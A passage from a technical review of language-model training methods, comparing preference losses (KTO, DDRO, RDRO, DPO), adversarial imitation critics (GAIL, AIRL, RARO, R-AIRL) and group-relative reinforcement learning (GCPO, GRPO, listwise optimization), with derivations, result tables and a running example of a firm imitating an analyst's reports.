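Many of these differences are small. On MMLU, a four-choice test, the Pythia models all scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The AlpacaEval gaps are larger. KTO's win rates were 66% to 74% and DDRO's were 53% to 60%, so KTO led by about 14 or 15 percentage points on every model. Higuchi and Suzuki understate this gap when they say that KTO slightly outperforms DDRO. DDRO led DPO by 4 to 8 points on the same test.

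Takahashi and colleagues used four newer models, two from Qwen 2.5 and two from Llama 3, all already trained to follow instructions. They measured AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and averaged them over three runs. UF-G has 6,088 preferred and 9,644 rejected responses. MIX-14K has 6,750 of each, with one of each for every prompt.

| Data and model | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
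| UF-G, Qwen 1.5B | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.6% | – |
| UF-G, Qwen 3B | 7.9% | 7.9% | 8.9% | – |
| UF-G, Llama 3B | 9.9% | 12.1% | 12.6% | – |
| UF-G, Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.7% | 17.3% | – |
| MIX-14K, Qwen 1.5B | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| MIX-14K, Qwen 3B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| MIX-14K, Llama 3B | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| MIX-14K, Llama 8B | 13.9% | 17.3% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average for every model, and its lead over both competing methods was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, it did about as well as DDRO. DPO, which used the pairs, was clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models. After training on UF-G, Llama 8B scored 70.1% on BBH with RDRO and 61.5% with DDRO, but after training on MIX-14K the two methods were about equal. The comparison with KTO may be unfair, because Takahashi and colleagues trained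 every method at the same learning rate, a tenth of the rate Higuchi and Suzuki took from the original KTO paper.

RDRO had larger gradients than KTO and the smoothed DDRO. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stability should mean avoiding exploding gradients and staying reasonably close to the reference policy, and RDRO was stable by that definition.

### When the mixture assumption is false

The assumption cannot have held for every model in these experiments, because each paper trained four models on the same responses, and one mixture cannot equal four different reference policies. The share of acceptable outputs also varies between prompts, since a model writes good replies to easy requests more often than to hard ones. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest estimating t separately for each prompt.

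Neither paper compares data that fit the assumption with data that don't. Takahashi and colleagues varied t in the loss, and RDRO beat DDRO at every value they tried on UF-G and matched it on MIX-14K. This shows that RDRO tolerates a wrong constant, but not that the policy converges to p⁺ when the responses come from somewhere other than the reference policy. A win rate could not detect that convergence.

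The firm would face this situation if it combined its analyst's reports with model outputs that the partners rejected. The table gives the policy that RDRO's loss favours with unlimited data, and the probability of D falls to zero in every row.

| Preferred set | Rejected set | t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | One that fits the mixture | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Accepted model outputs | Rejected model outputs, all D | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
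| Exemplars | Rejected model outputs, all D | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Exemplars | Rejected model outputs, all D | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In the third row, the exemplars have no effect on the split between A, B and C. None of the three appears in the rejected set, so the loss multiplies each one's reference probability by 1/0.7, however often the analyst writes it. This removes the boilerplate and lowers the forward KL from 0.468 to 0.112 nats, but more data will not reduce the remaining error.

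The assumption also limits how far the ideal policy can be from the reference. Since p⁺/π_ref never exceeds 1/t, the forward KL from p⁺ to π_ref is at most ln(1/t), or 0.94 nats for the value of 0.39 that Takahashi and colleagues used on UF-G. A divergence that small is plausible if people selected the preferred outputs from the model's own. But an analyst who writes independently could easily be 20 nats from the reference, which would require t to be below about two in a billion. The bound on the ratio would then be too high to stabilize training much.

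The rejected outputs also take work to collect. In both papers, language models supplied the scores or labels, so no stakeholder had to read anything. If 30% of the model's reports are boilerplate, the partners would find about 15 rejects by reading 50. Once the share falls to 1%, they would have to read about 1,500 to find 15.

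## Training a critic to tell exemplars from model outputs

The trainer knows which reports the analyst wrote and which the model wrote, so a classifier can learn to separate them without labels from the partners. In adversarial imitation, this classifier is a separate network, called a discriminator or critic, and its output becomes the policy's reward. The policy learns to write reports that the critic classifies as the analyst's, and the critic then learns from the new reports.

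*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this method, known as GAIL, for simulated physical control tasks. It trains a policy to match how often an expert takes each action in each situation. Ho and Ermon argue that an exact match is useless with a finite sample, because the policy would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. A trainer who copies the frequencies of five reports has the same problem. GAIL instead uses a penalty that grows smoothly with the mismatch, and the critic estimates that penalty.

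### The best critic and the divergence it measures

Let D(y) be the critic's probability that output y is an exemplar. Given equal numbers of exemplars and model outputs, the critic maximises

average of ln D over exemplars + average of ln(1 − D) over the model's outputs

This is the same one-at-a-time classification as in GSIL, so the best critic again gives the density ratio, here as D/(1 − D) = p/π. Rearranged, that is

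D*(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + π(y) )

With this critic, the total is 2 JS(p, π) − 2 ln 2. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, π) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(π ‖ m), where m = (p + π)/2

*Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) omits the factors of 1/2, which changes only the scale. For the four replies, the divergence is 0.139 nats. It never exceeds ln 2, so it stays finite even with reply D, which made the reverse KL infinite.

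The policy is trained to lower the critic's total. Only the second average depends on the policy, so the policy's reward is −ln(1 − D), the form that *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives. If the critic is optimal and stays fixed during the update, a small step that increases this reward lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence. GAIL also rewards the policy for high entropy, which moves the optimum slightly away from the ideal policy and gives boilerplate some probability even with unlimited exemplars.

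### How the reward changes the divergence

The same critic can be used to minimize other divergences. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compare three rewards, including GAIL's and one from a method called AIRL, ln D − ln(1 − D). For the best critic, the AIRL reward equals ln(p/π), and its average over the model's outputs is minus the reverse KL. Sun and van der Schaar derive the same reward for language models. Reverse KL can't be computed directly because p(y) is unknown, but this reward needs only the ratio p/π, which the critic estimates from samples.

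The third reward, from their own method, FAIRL, is −(p/π) ln(p/π). Its average over the model's outputs is minus the forward KL.

| Reply | D* | GAIL reward | AIRL reward | FAIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 | −3.30 |
| C | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.69 | −1.39 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

GAIL and AIRL give their highest rewards to B and C, which the model writes too rarely. FAIRL gives B and C its lowest rewards, and D's reward of 0 is above the average of −0.468. A small step with the critic fixed would therefore make B and C rarer, make D more common and raise the forward KL. The formula for the average is correct, but it doesn't account for the ratios changing with the policy. A reward of p/π, which is 1, 3, 2 and 0 for A, B, C and D, would follow the forward KL gradient with a fixed critic. AIRL needs no correction because the extra term from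 the changing ratios averages to zero.

Even a small change to GAIL's reward affects what training minimizes. Ghasemipour and colleagues write the reward as ln D, where D is the critic's probability that the expert produced the output. Maximizing this reward with the critic fixed lowers the reverse KL divergence minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The best divergence depends on whether the stakeholder wants the model to reproduce all the modes in the exemplars. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for reverse KL because imitating any one of the expert's modes is enough in many tasks. They also argue that GAIL and behaviour cloning often blend modes, producing behaviour the expert never shows.

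Adversarial methods greatly outperformed behaviour cloning in simulated control when demonstrations were few. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to matching the situations that the expert visits, and less to the mode-seeking divergence. That explanation applies poorly to language models, because the "situation" in a text is the prompt and the tokens so far, and supervised fine-tuning already minimises the forward KL between whole texts. Any advantage from a critic for text must therefore have another source, perhaps that judging a text is simpler than writing one.

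### What the critic has to supply

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) states GAIL's optimum for a critic of infinite capacity. The derivation also assumes unlimited exemplars and a critic that returns to its optimum after every policy update. With only five exemplars, the trainer has to restrict the critic, as with the contrastive scores.

The reward for an unfamiliar output then depends on how the restricted critic generalises. The correct AIRL reward for D is −∞, but a real network might give −4 or −12, and the firm's five reports contain no information about which is better. The critic therefore replaces the missing probabilities with assumptions built into its architecture and training.

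A critic can also be too limited. Ho and Ermon point out that imitation fails when the class of reward functions cannot explain the expert's behaviour. Suppose a critic recognises boilerplate but can't tell A, B and C apart. It would give all three the same reward, so it couldn't distinguish the exemplars from any mixture of the three, even if the policy always wrote A. Training would then minimise only a coarser divergence over two categories, boilerplate and everything else.

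### A critic that sees both answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the adversarial game to models that reason before they answer. The exemplars contain answers but no reasoning, so computing an exemplar's likelihood would require summing over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which is infeasible. The paper's method, RARO, instead trains a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

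The first version of the critic was given one answer and labelled it "expert" or "policy". The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy received a reward of 1 when the critic labelled its answer "expert". As the policy improves, this critic has to guess, so the rewards become mostly noise. The final version is given an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and it either tries to pick the expert's answer or declares a tie.

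| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

On the two mathematical tasks, the critic does better by declaring a tie when it is less than 55% sure of its choice. For poetry, the critic's tie reward was 0.5, so declaring a tie never gives a higher expected reward than guessing.

Suppose a critic for the four replies uses the true density ratios of 1, 3, 2 and 0. It picks the reply with the higher ratio and declares a tie only when both replies are of the same type. The policy's expected reward is then 0.30 for writing A, 0.88 for B, 0.62 for C and 0 for D. The average over the policy's outputs is 0.30, so training makes B and C more likely, makes D less likely and leaves A unchanged, as the forward KL gradient does. If the critic stayed fixed, though, the policy would end up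 writing only B.

When the policy matches the ideal, every comparison is a tie, so all the advantages are zero and the critic stops changing the policy. Training can also stop slightly before that point. A policy that wrote A, B and C with probabilities of 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18 would also get only ties, leaving a forward KL of just 0.003 nats.

Cai and colleagues use several devices to keep the game stable:

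- One language model plays both roles, and each update uses a mixed batch of answers and verdicts. Weights on the two losses control how fast each role learns.
- Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers. This stops the policy from returning to tricks that the critic has forgotten.
- The update leaves out responses that are too long, and it does not divide advantages by the standard deviation or losses by response length.

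The shared model keeps the extra computation moderate. A RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than one with a verifier, a program that checks the answer, though RARO also needed more steps.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the exemplars for about 131,000 of these puzzles. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The poetry task used roughly 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also scored the model's poems and compared them with the originals.

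The baselines included fine-tuning on the exemplars and "rationalisation", in which the untrained model first writes an explanation for each exemplar. Iterative DPO ranks exemplars above the model's own outputs over three rounds, much like self-play without a separate critic. RL-Logit rewards the model when its reasoning makes the expert's answer more likely.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poem score, 7B | Wins against poets, 7B |
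|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Rationalisation | 12.5% | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO, best round | 40.4% | 36.9% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| RL-Logit | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

RARO beat every verifier-free baseline on all three tasks. It also avoided the collapses seen in iterative DPO, whose poem score on the smallest model dropped from 48.6 to 10.3 between the first and second rounds. But RARO's advantage depends on having enough tokens to reason. On Countdown, it scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, below fine-tuning, and 61.3% with 4,096.

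RARO's results support the idea that a critic helps most when answers are easy to judge. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO was 3.3 points behind the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes simple arithmetic, and 9.6 points behind on DeepMath, where checking often means solving the problem.

The critic can also choose among the model's own answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 candidates, this raised the largest model's DeepMath accuracy from about 58% to 68.4%. For poems, the win rate stayed at 25.0% and the score rose by only two points. Training the critic to tell poets' work from the model's seems to have taught it little about which of the model's poems are better.

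The experiments on the smallest model show which devices matter.

| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning scored 35.7% on this model, so RARO without the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning has no advantage over it. Cai and colleagues call every drop significant, but each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the first two drops could easily be noise.

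Without reasoning, the critic labeled every comparison a tie and the policy stopped learning. In the full version, the critic also settled at about 70% ties. If the policy was right about 41% of the time during training as well, then in at least 29% of comparisons the critic labeled a tie when the policy's answer was wrong.

None of these tests measures whether the policy's outputs are as varied as the expert's. The critic also learned from tens of thousands of exemplars, far more than the firm has.

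### Critics that learn style

As in self-play, any difference between the exemplars and the model's outputs can drive the training, even a date format. If style is easier to learn than judgement, it will dominate the critic's reward. Sun and van der Schaar warn about this in their experiments, which trained GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on exemplars written by GPT-4. The problem can get worse after fine-tuning, because the remaining differences between outputs and exemplars are then more likely to be superficial.

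One remedy is to leave the exemplars out of the critic's training. The positive examples come from the fine-tuned model and the negative ones from the original model, so both have a similar style. The critic then picks the best of several outputs from the fine-tuned model. With GPT-4 as the judge, these picks beat ordinary fine-tuned outputs 93% of the time on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. They did about as well as picks by a reward model trained on human comparisons. Against those, they won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness, and won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness.

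The best critic for this task is the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which the trainer could compute without a critic. This ratio contains no information about the exemplars beyond what fine-tuning already put into the model. The method therefore pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning moved it and will repeat any mistake in that direction.

### Answer agreement and corrupted exemplars

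*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) keeps the exemplars but changes the labels. Its method, R-AIRL, treats the expert's solutions and any model solution that reaches the same final answer as positive examples. The negatives are model solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that the trainer has corrupted, for instance by changing a number or changing a plus sign to a minus. Expert and model writing both appear under each label, so style no longer identifies the label.

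The critic scores solutions token by token and uses the AIRL reward, ln D − ln(1 − D). The trainer can use the score at every token, at every fifteenth token or only at the end. Using it only at the end usually worked best for training.

| Benchmark | Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| | R-AIRL, final score | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
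| | Verifier | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | Fine-tuning | 48.1% | 47.2% | 53.9% |
| | R-AIRL, final score | 48.5% | 43.3% | 55.6% |
| | Verifier | 53.5% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
| MedReason (medicine) | Fine-tuning | 65.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| | R-AIRL, final score | 67.1% | 77.6% | 68.9% |
| | Verifier | 69.2% | 82.8% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings, but only the three gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The comparison also leaves out the original models, which had already learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning them on short human solutions may have made them worse at school mathematics, which would inflate R-AIRL's gain.

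Fanconi and colleagues changed the labels step by step on GSM8K, using a 3-billion-parameter model. With plain expert-versus-model labels, accuracy was 31%. Adding answer agreement raised it to 56%. Adding all the corruptions didn't change accuracy further, but it did improve the critic. The probability that the critic scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one rose from 62% to 77% with answer agreement, then to 85% with the corruptions. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

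These results are good evidence that a critic trained on source labels learns style. They are weaker evidence about learning without a verifier, because checking a solution against an expert's correct final answer is nearly what a verifier does. Using a verifier's result directly as the reward also worked better in all nine settings.

The learned reward was more broadly useful for choosing among finished solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised a badly trained model's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%, which was still lower than with fine-tuning. A sharp drop in the score could also help locate an error. Scoring every fifteenth token identified the part of a solution containing the error 66% to 86% of the time, compared with 52% to 56% by chance.

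Client reports have no final answer to compare, so the firm could use only half of this method. The trainer could swap figures in the analyst's reports or reverse a recommendation, and the critic would learn to notice such errors. It would not learn whether the firm likes tables, because the trainer would already need to know the firm's preferences to make reports that deliberately violate them.

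### When the critic is too good or out of date

In RARO, a critic that always recognised the analyst's reports would give every model report a reward of 0, so all the advantages would be zero even though some reports might be much better than others. GAIL's reward is also close to zero for every output the critic confidently rejects. Methods that divide by the standard deviation of the group, such as R-AIRL, turn tiny differences between such rewards into full-sized updates, so the policy may learn from the critic's noise.

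R-AIRL clips extreme rewards and keeps the critic current by training it three times for every policy update. Its rewards could still rise without any gain in accuracy, most often when the critic scored every token. For the Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, that version reached 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the version that used only the final score.

The reward also changes whenever the critic is trained on new outputs. Without the replay buffer, RARO's critic began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps and eventually output a tie every time. Even with the buffer, the rewards oscillated on poetry, and Cai and colleagues report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. They don't settle whether this is because several styles are equally good or because training is unstable.

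Like SPIN's reuse of older outputs, the replay buffer can push a policy away from the ideal after the policy has reached it. If half of the critic's negatives still come from the untrained model when the policy reaches the ideal, the ratios are 1 for A, 1.5 for B, 1.33 for C and 0 for D, so the critic scores B and C above A. The error shrinks only as newer outputs fill the buffer.

If training with source labels fully succeeds, the best critic gives every output a probability of one half, so the firm could not use it to rank next quarter's drafts. R-AIRL's critic can stay useful after training because its labels separate right answers from wrong ones, and that difference remains when the policy writes like the expert.

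## Exemplars in group-relative reinforcement learning

RARO and R-AIRL turn a critic's scores into group-relative advantages, and ARCANE does the same with its returns. In all three, a group whose outputs all get the same reward provides no training signal. When a program checks answers to mathematics problems, this happens whenever all the model's attempts are wrong, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (GCPO; Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by putting a correct solution into the group.

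### One exemplar among failures

For each problem, the model writes G solutions and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. If any solution is correct, GCPO makes an ordinary GRPO update. If all fail, it replaces one with a reference solution, gives that solution a reward of 1, and recomputes the advantages.

To find the new advantages, let the exemplar's reward be a and each failure's reward be b, with a greater than b. The mean is b + (a − b)/G. The exemplar is therefore (a − b)(G − 1)/G above the mean, and each failure is (a − b)/G below it. The standard deviation is (a − b)√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it gives

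exemplar: √(G − 1)

each failure: −1/√(G − 1)

With G = 8, these weights are 2.65 and −0.38. With the 16 solutions that Wu and colleagues use, they are 3.87 and −0.26.

The rewards a and b have cancelled, so any two values give the same weights. An exemplar with a reward of 10 among outputs with rewards of 0 gets a weight of 2.65, and so does an exemplar with a reward of 8.1 among outputs with rewards of 8.0. This doesn't matter for GCPO, because its verifier returns only 0 or 1. But if the firm's partners marked reports out of ten, a prompt where the model already wrote almost as well as the analyst would get as strong an update as one where it wrote nonsense.

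Subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the size of the reward gap. With G = 8, the exemplar's weight would then be 8.75 in the first case and 0.0875 in the second.

### Why the update is biased

GCPO's first step after sampling raises the exemplar's average log-probability per token and lowers the same quantity averaged over the failures. As in GRPO, clipping limits the update. Raising an exemplar token's probability above 1.28 times its value under the old policy does not improve the objective further, nor does lowering a failure token's probability below 0.8 times its old value.

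Wu and colleagues state that this is not an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. An unbiased estimate needs outputs sampled from the policy, or a correction that weights each outside output by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under its source. If the policy's log-probability for a 1,000-token solution were 0.1 nats per token lower than the source's, this weight would be e^−100, and the exemplar would have almost no effect. GCPO omits the correction, which biases the estimate but lets the policy learn from the exemplar.

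On hard problems, the failures contribute little to GCPO's expected first step. Let s be the model's probability of solving the problem. Ignoring the averaging over tokens, the average of ∇ ln π(y) over wrong solutions is ∇ ln(1 − s), so pushing the failures down adds ∇s/(1 − s) to the update. If the model solves the problem one time in a thousand, this term is roughly a thousandth of the size of the exemplar's. The expected first step is therefore almost the same as fine-tuning on the reference solution, much as in the linear version of SPIN. With averaging over tokens, pushing the failures down also favours longer outputs.

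### Results on mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained two models on 9,975 problems. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote the reference solutions in up to 32 attempts per problem, and the researchers left out problems it never solved. The table gives average accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO, and LUFFY mixes outside solutions into the reinforcement learning itself, using a form of importance correction.

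| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.2% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 36.8% | – |
| LUFFY | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| GSPO | 43.6% | 65.8% |
| DAPO | 44.7% | 66.3% |
| GCPO | 47.6% | 67.0% |

The gain on the smaller model is substantial. On the larger one, GCPO leads LUFFY by half a point, and Wu and colleagues give no error estimates. The benchmarks may also partly measure whether a model formats its answer as expected, since the untrained small model scored 10.9% on MMLU-STEM, a four-choice test on which guessing would give 25%.

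Three variants of the small model show which choices mattered, using the average of the four benchmarks on which all of them were tested.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% |
| Exemplar in every group | 19.6% |
| Negative weight for the exemplar too | 22.9% |
| GCPO with a KL penalty | 26.5% |
| GCPO | 27.2% |

Adding the exemplar to every group left the model slightly worse than before training. It isn't clear whether the model's own correct solutions then counted as failures. If they did, this would be an extreme case of the self-play problem described earlier, where training lowers the probability of outputs that are as good as the exemplar.

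The third row shows that the method needs the exemplar. Wu and colleagues conclude from it that the method needs the contrast between exemplar and failures, but the experiments can't show how much the failures add. No variant raised the exemplar's probability without lowering that of the failures.

According to the paper, both models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs before these experiments. The reference solutions were therefore probably close to what the models could write themselves. An analyst's reports might be much further away.

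GCPO also uses an exemplar less as the model improves, because it becomes rarer for every attempt to fail. With 16 attempts, all of them fail 85% of the time if the model solves the problem one time in a hundred, 19% if it solves one in ten, and 3% if it solves one in five. In the four-reply example, if the partners accepted every A, B and C, a group of eight would fail only when all eight replies were boilerplate, which would happen about once in 15,000 groups. The firm's exemplars would almost never enter the training, so they could not correct how rarely the model writes B.

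### The policy at which GRPO stops

Since the exemplar drops out, the final policy depends on what group-relative updates optimise. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work this out for GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They ignore clipping and look for a stationary policy, one that is already the best response to groups sampled from itself.

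For each sampled output y, GRPO's penalty is x − ln x − 1, where x is π_ref(y)/π(y). On outputs sampled from the current policy, this averages to KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty. But GRPO keeps the samples fixed when it differentiates, so the derivative of the average penalty with respect to π(y) is 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y). Apart from the constant, this is the derivative of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the other direction.

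At a stationary policy, A(y) minus β times that derivative must be the same for every output. Advantages average to zero, so the common value is zero as well, and

π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

The standard objective, expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), instead gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

The two formulas differ in shape, because one divides by a linear function and the other multiplies by an exponential. The standard formula uses an output's reward, whereas GRPO's uses how that output compares with the policy's other outputs.

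In this example, a prompt has two possible replies, one good and one poor. The reference policy writes the good one 10% of the time, and β is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library. The table gives the probability of the good reply at the end of training.

| Difference in reward | Standard objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
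| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| 1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

When two replies differ in reward by 0.01, the standard objective barely moves the policy, while GRPO almost eliminates the poorer reply. In a group of two, GRPO always gives the better reply an advantage of 1 and the other −1, so the probability p of the better reply does not depend on the size of the reward difference. It satisfies p² − (1 − β)p − βp_ref = 0, where p_ref is the better reply's probability under the reference policy.

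Noise in the scores restores some information about the size of the difference in score. Groups of two lead to a probability of 0.93 when the good reply gets the higher score 75% of the time, and 0.17 when it does so 51% of the time. GRPO with pairs therefore responds to how reliably one output scores higher than another, and a small but consistent difference counts as much as a large one.

Large groups push the policy harder because differences in reward are divided by the standard deviation. As the policy concentrates on one reply, the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as an effective penalty of β times the standard deviation, which weakens as the policy moves away from the reference.

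*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) derives a different formula, with π proportional to π_ref exp(A/β). The paper presents it as consistent with Vojnovic and Yun's result, but the formula assumes that the penalty is the true KL(π ‖ π_ref). The two formulas nearly agree when A is much smaller than β and differ widely otherwise. With two replies, neither formula depends on the size of the reward difference. Recovering the standard objective requires both using the true KL penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

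The stationary policy also helps to explain why GCPO can work. With groups of two and β = 0.04, the good reply has a probability of at least 0.96 under the stationary policy, however rare it is under the reference policy, as long as its probability there isn't zero. In practice, a reply with a probability of one in a billion never appears in a group, so training proceeds as if its probability were zero. The exemplar makes the reply likely enough to be sampled, and ordinary GRPO can then raise its probability further.

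### A derivation that allows outside outputs

Vojnovic and Yun assume that the policy generates every output in the group, but an exemplar does not come from the policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar update without that assumption. This update subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

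They start from the aim of raising expected reward while staying close to the current policy π_t, with τ as the weight on the KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_t exp(r/τ). Taking logarithms shows that under this policy the adjusted reward

r(y) − τ ln [ π(y) / π_t(y) ]

is the same for every output. This is the consistency condition. It can be checked on any two outputs, whoever wrote them.

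A trainer can therefore penalise the squared difference in adjusted reward between every pair in the group. Before the first step, π equals π_t, so the logarithms are zero and only the differences in reward remain. Adding up the gradients over all pairs gives an update proportional to

Σ ( rᵢ − mean reward ) ∇ ln π(yᵢ)

This is the group-relative update. In a group with one exemplar and seven failures, the exemplar has weight 7/8 and each failure has weight −1/8, the same ratio as in GCPO. Apart from step size and the averaging over tokens, GCPO's first step is therefore a legitimate step towards a policy that makes the exemplar more likely.

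The derivation permits training on outside data but does not guarantee a good result. Suppose replies A, B and D are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and a fixed training set contains 5% A, 80% B and 15% D. The mean reward is 0.77. Each update raises A's softmax score in proportion to 0.05 × 0.23, or 0.0115, and B's in proportion to 0.80 × 0.13, or 0.104. A policy that keeps training on this set will end up always writing B, although A is better. Yao and colleagues make the same point with a three-action example, and recommend limiting each update and choosing the training data deliberately. They also argue that clipping matters much more than importance correction in GRPO, which supports the use of clipping without importance correction in GCPO.

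### Aiming at an explicit target

A single gradient step towards a target leaves open how far the policy should go. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, write the target down. For K sampled responses, they turn the policy into a distribution over the group,

P = softmax of ln [ π(yₖ) / π_b(yₖ) ]

where π_b is the policy that wrote the responses. Before training on the group, P gives each response 1/K. They prove that the first step of a group-relative update is also the first step in minimising KL(P ‖ w), where w is the softmax of the advantages. Each way of computing advantages therefore implies a target.

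The table applies this to a group of eight that includes one exemplar. It shows the exemplar's share of the group's probability under the target; that share starts at 12.5%.

| Advantage | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean (Dr. GRPO) | 28% | 14% |
| Also divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 75% | 75% |
| Divided by the mean instead (MaxRL) | 99.8% | 15% |

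GRPO has the same target in both cases. The other two respond to the size of the gap, though in different ways.

Listwise Policy Optimization sets the target directly as the softmax of reward divided by τ, adjusted for any difference between the current policy and π_b. It then minimises either KL(w ‖ P) or KL(P ‖ w). With KL(w ‖ P), the weight on each response's gradient is Pₖ − wₖ. For the GRPO target in the table, the exemplar's weight starts at −0.62 and each failure's at 0.09. These weights go to zero as P approaches the target. GRPO's advantages stay the same while it trains on a group, and only clipping stops the policy from moving further.

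However, training may rarely reach the target. Qu and colleagues define a response's log-probability as an average over its tokens. If P uses that definition, the exemplar would have to gain about 3 nats per token relative to the failures, which is an enormous change. The target would then mainly set the direction and strength of each update.

The experiments cover logic puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry. Both methods in each comparison use the same τ, so they have the same target and differ only in how they approach it. Each version of the listwise method had higher average accuracy than its group-relative counterpart in 13 of 15 comparisons. A version that fitted the target by weighted likelihood, raising each response's likelihood in proportion to wₖ without comparing it with the others, did far worse.

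If w gave all its weight to an exemplar, KL(w ‖ P) would be the contrastive loss from earlier with β = 1, apart from the averaging over tokens. But the labels mean different things. In the contrastive loss, reply B is sometimes the exemplar and sometimes a negative, and we can infer the ideal policy from how often each happens. In the listwise method, B has the same reward every time it appears.

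### A loss that bounds the distance to the target

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, connect the value of a contrastive loss to the distance from the best policy. Their target is the standard one, π\* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). Like Yao and colleagues, they use the fact that the adjusted reward

R(y) = r(y) − β ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

is constant when π equals π\*. Their loss measures how far it is from constant on outputs from a behaviour policy π_b, which may be an older version of the model:

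J = β ln ( average of exp(R/β) ) − average of R

It is zero only at the target, and they prove that

KL(π ‖ π\*) ≤ C J / β, where C is the largest value of π(y)/π_b(y) over all outputs y

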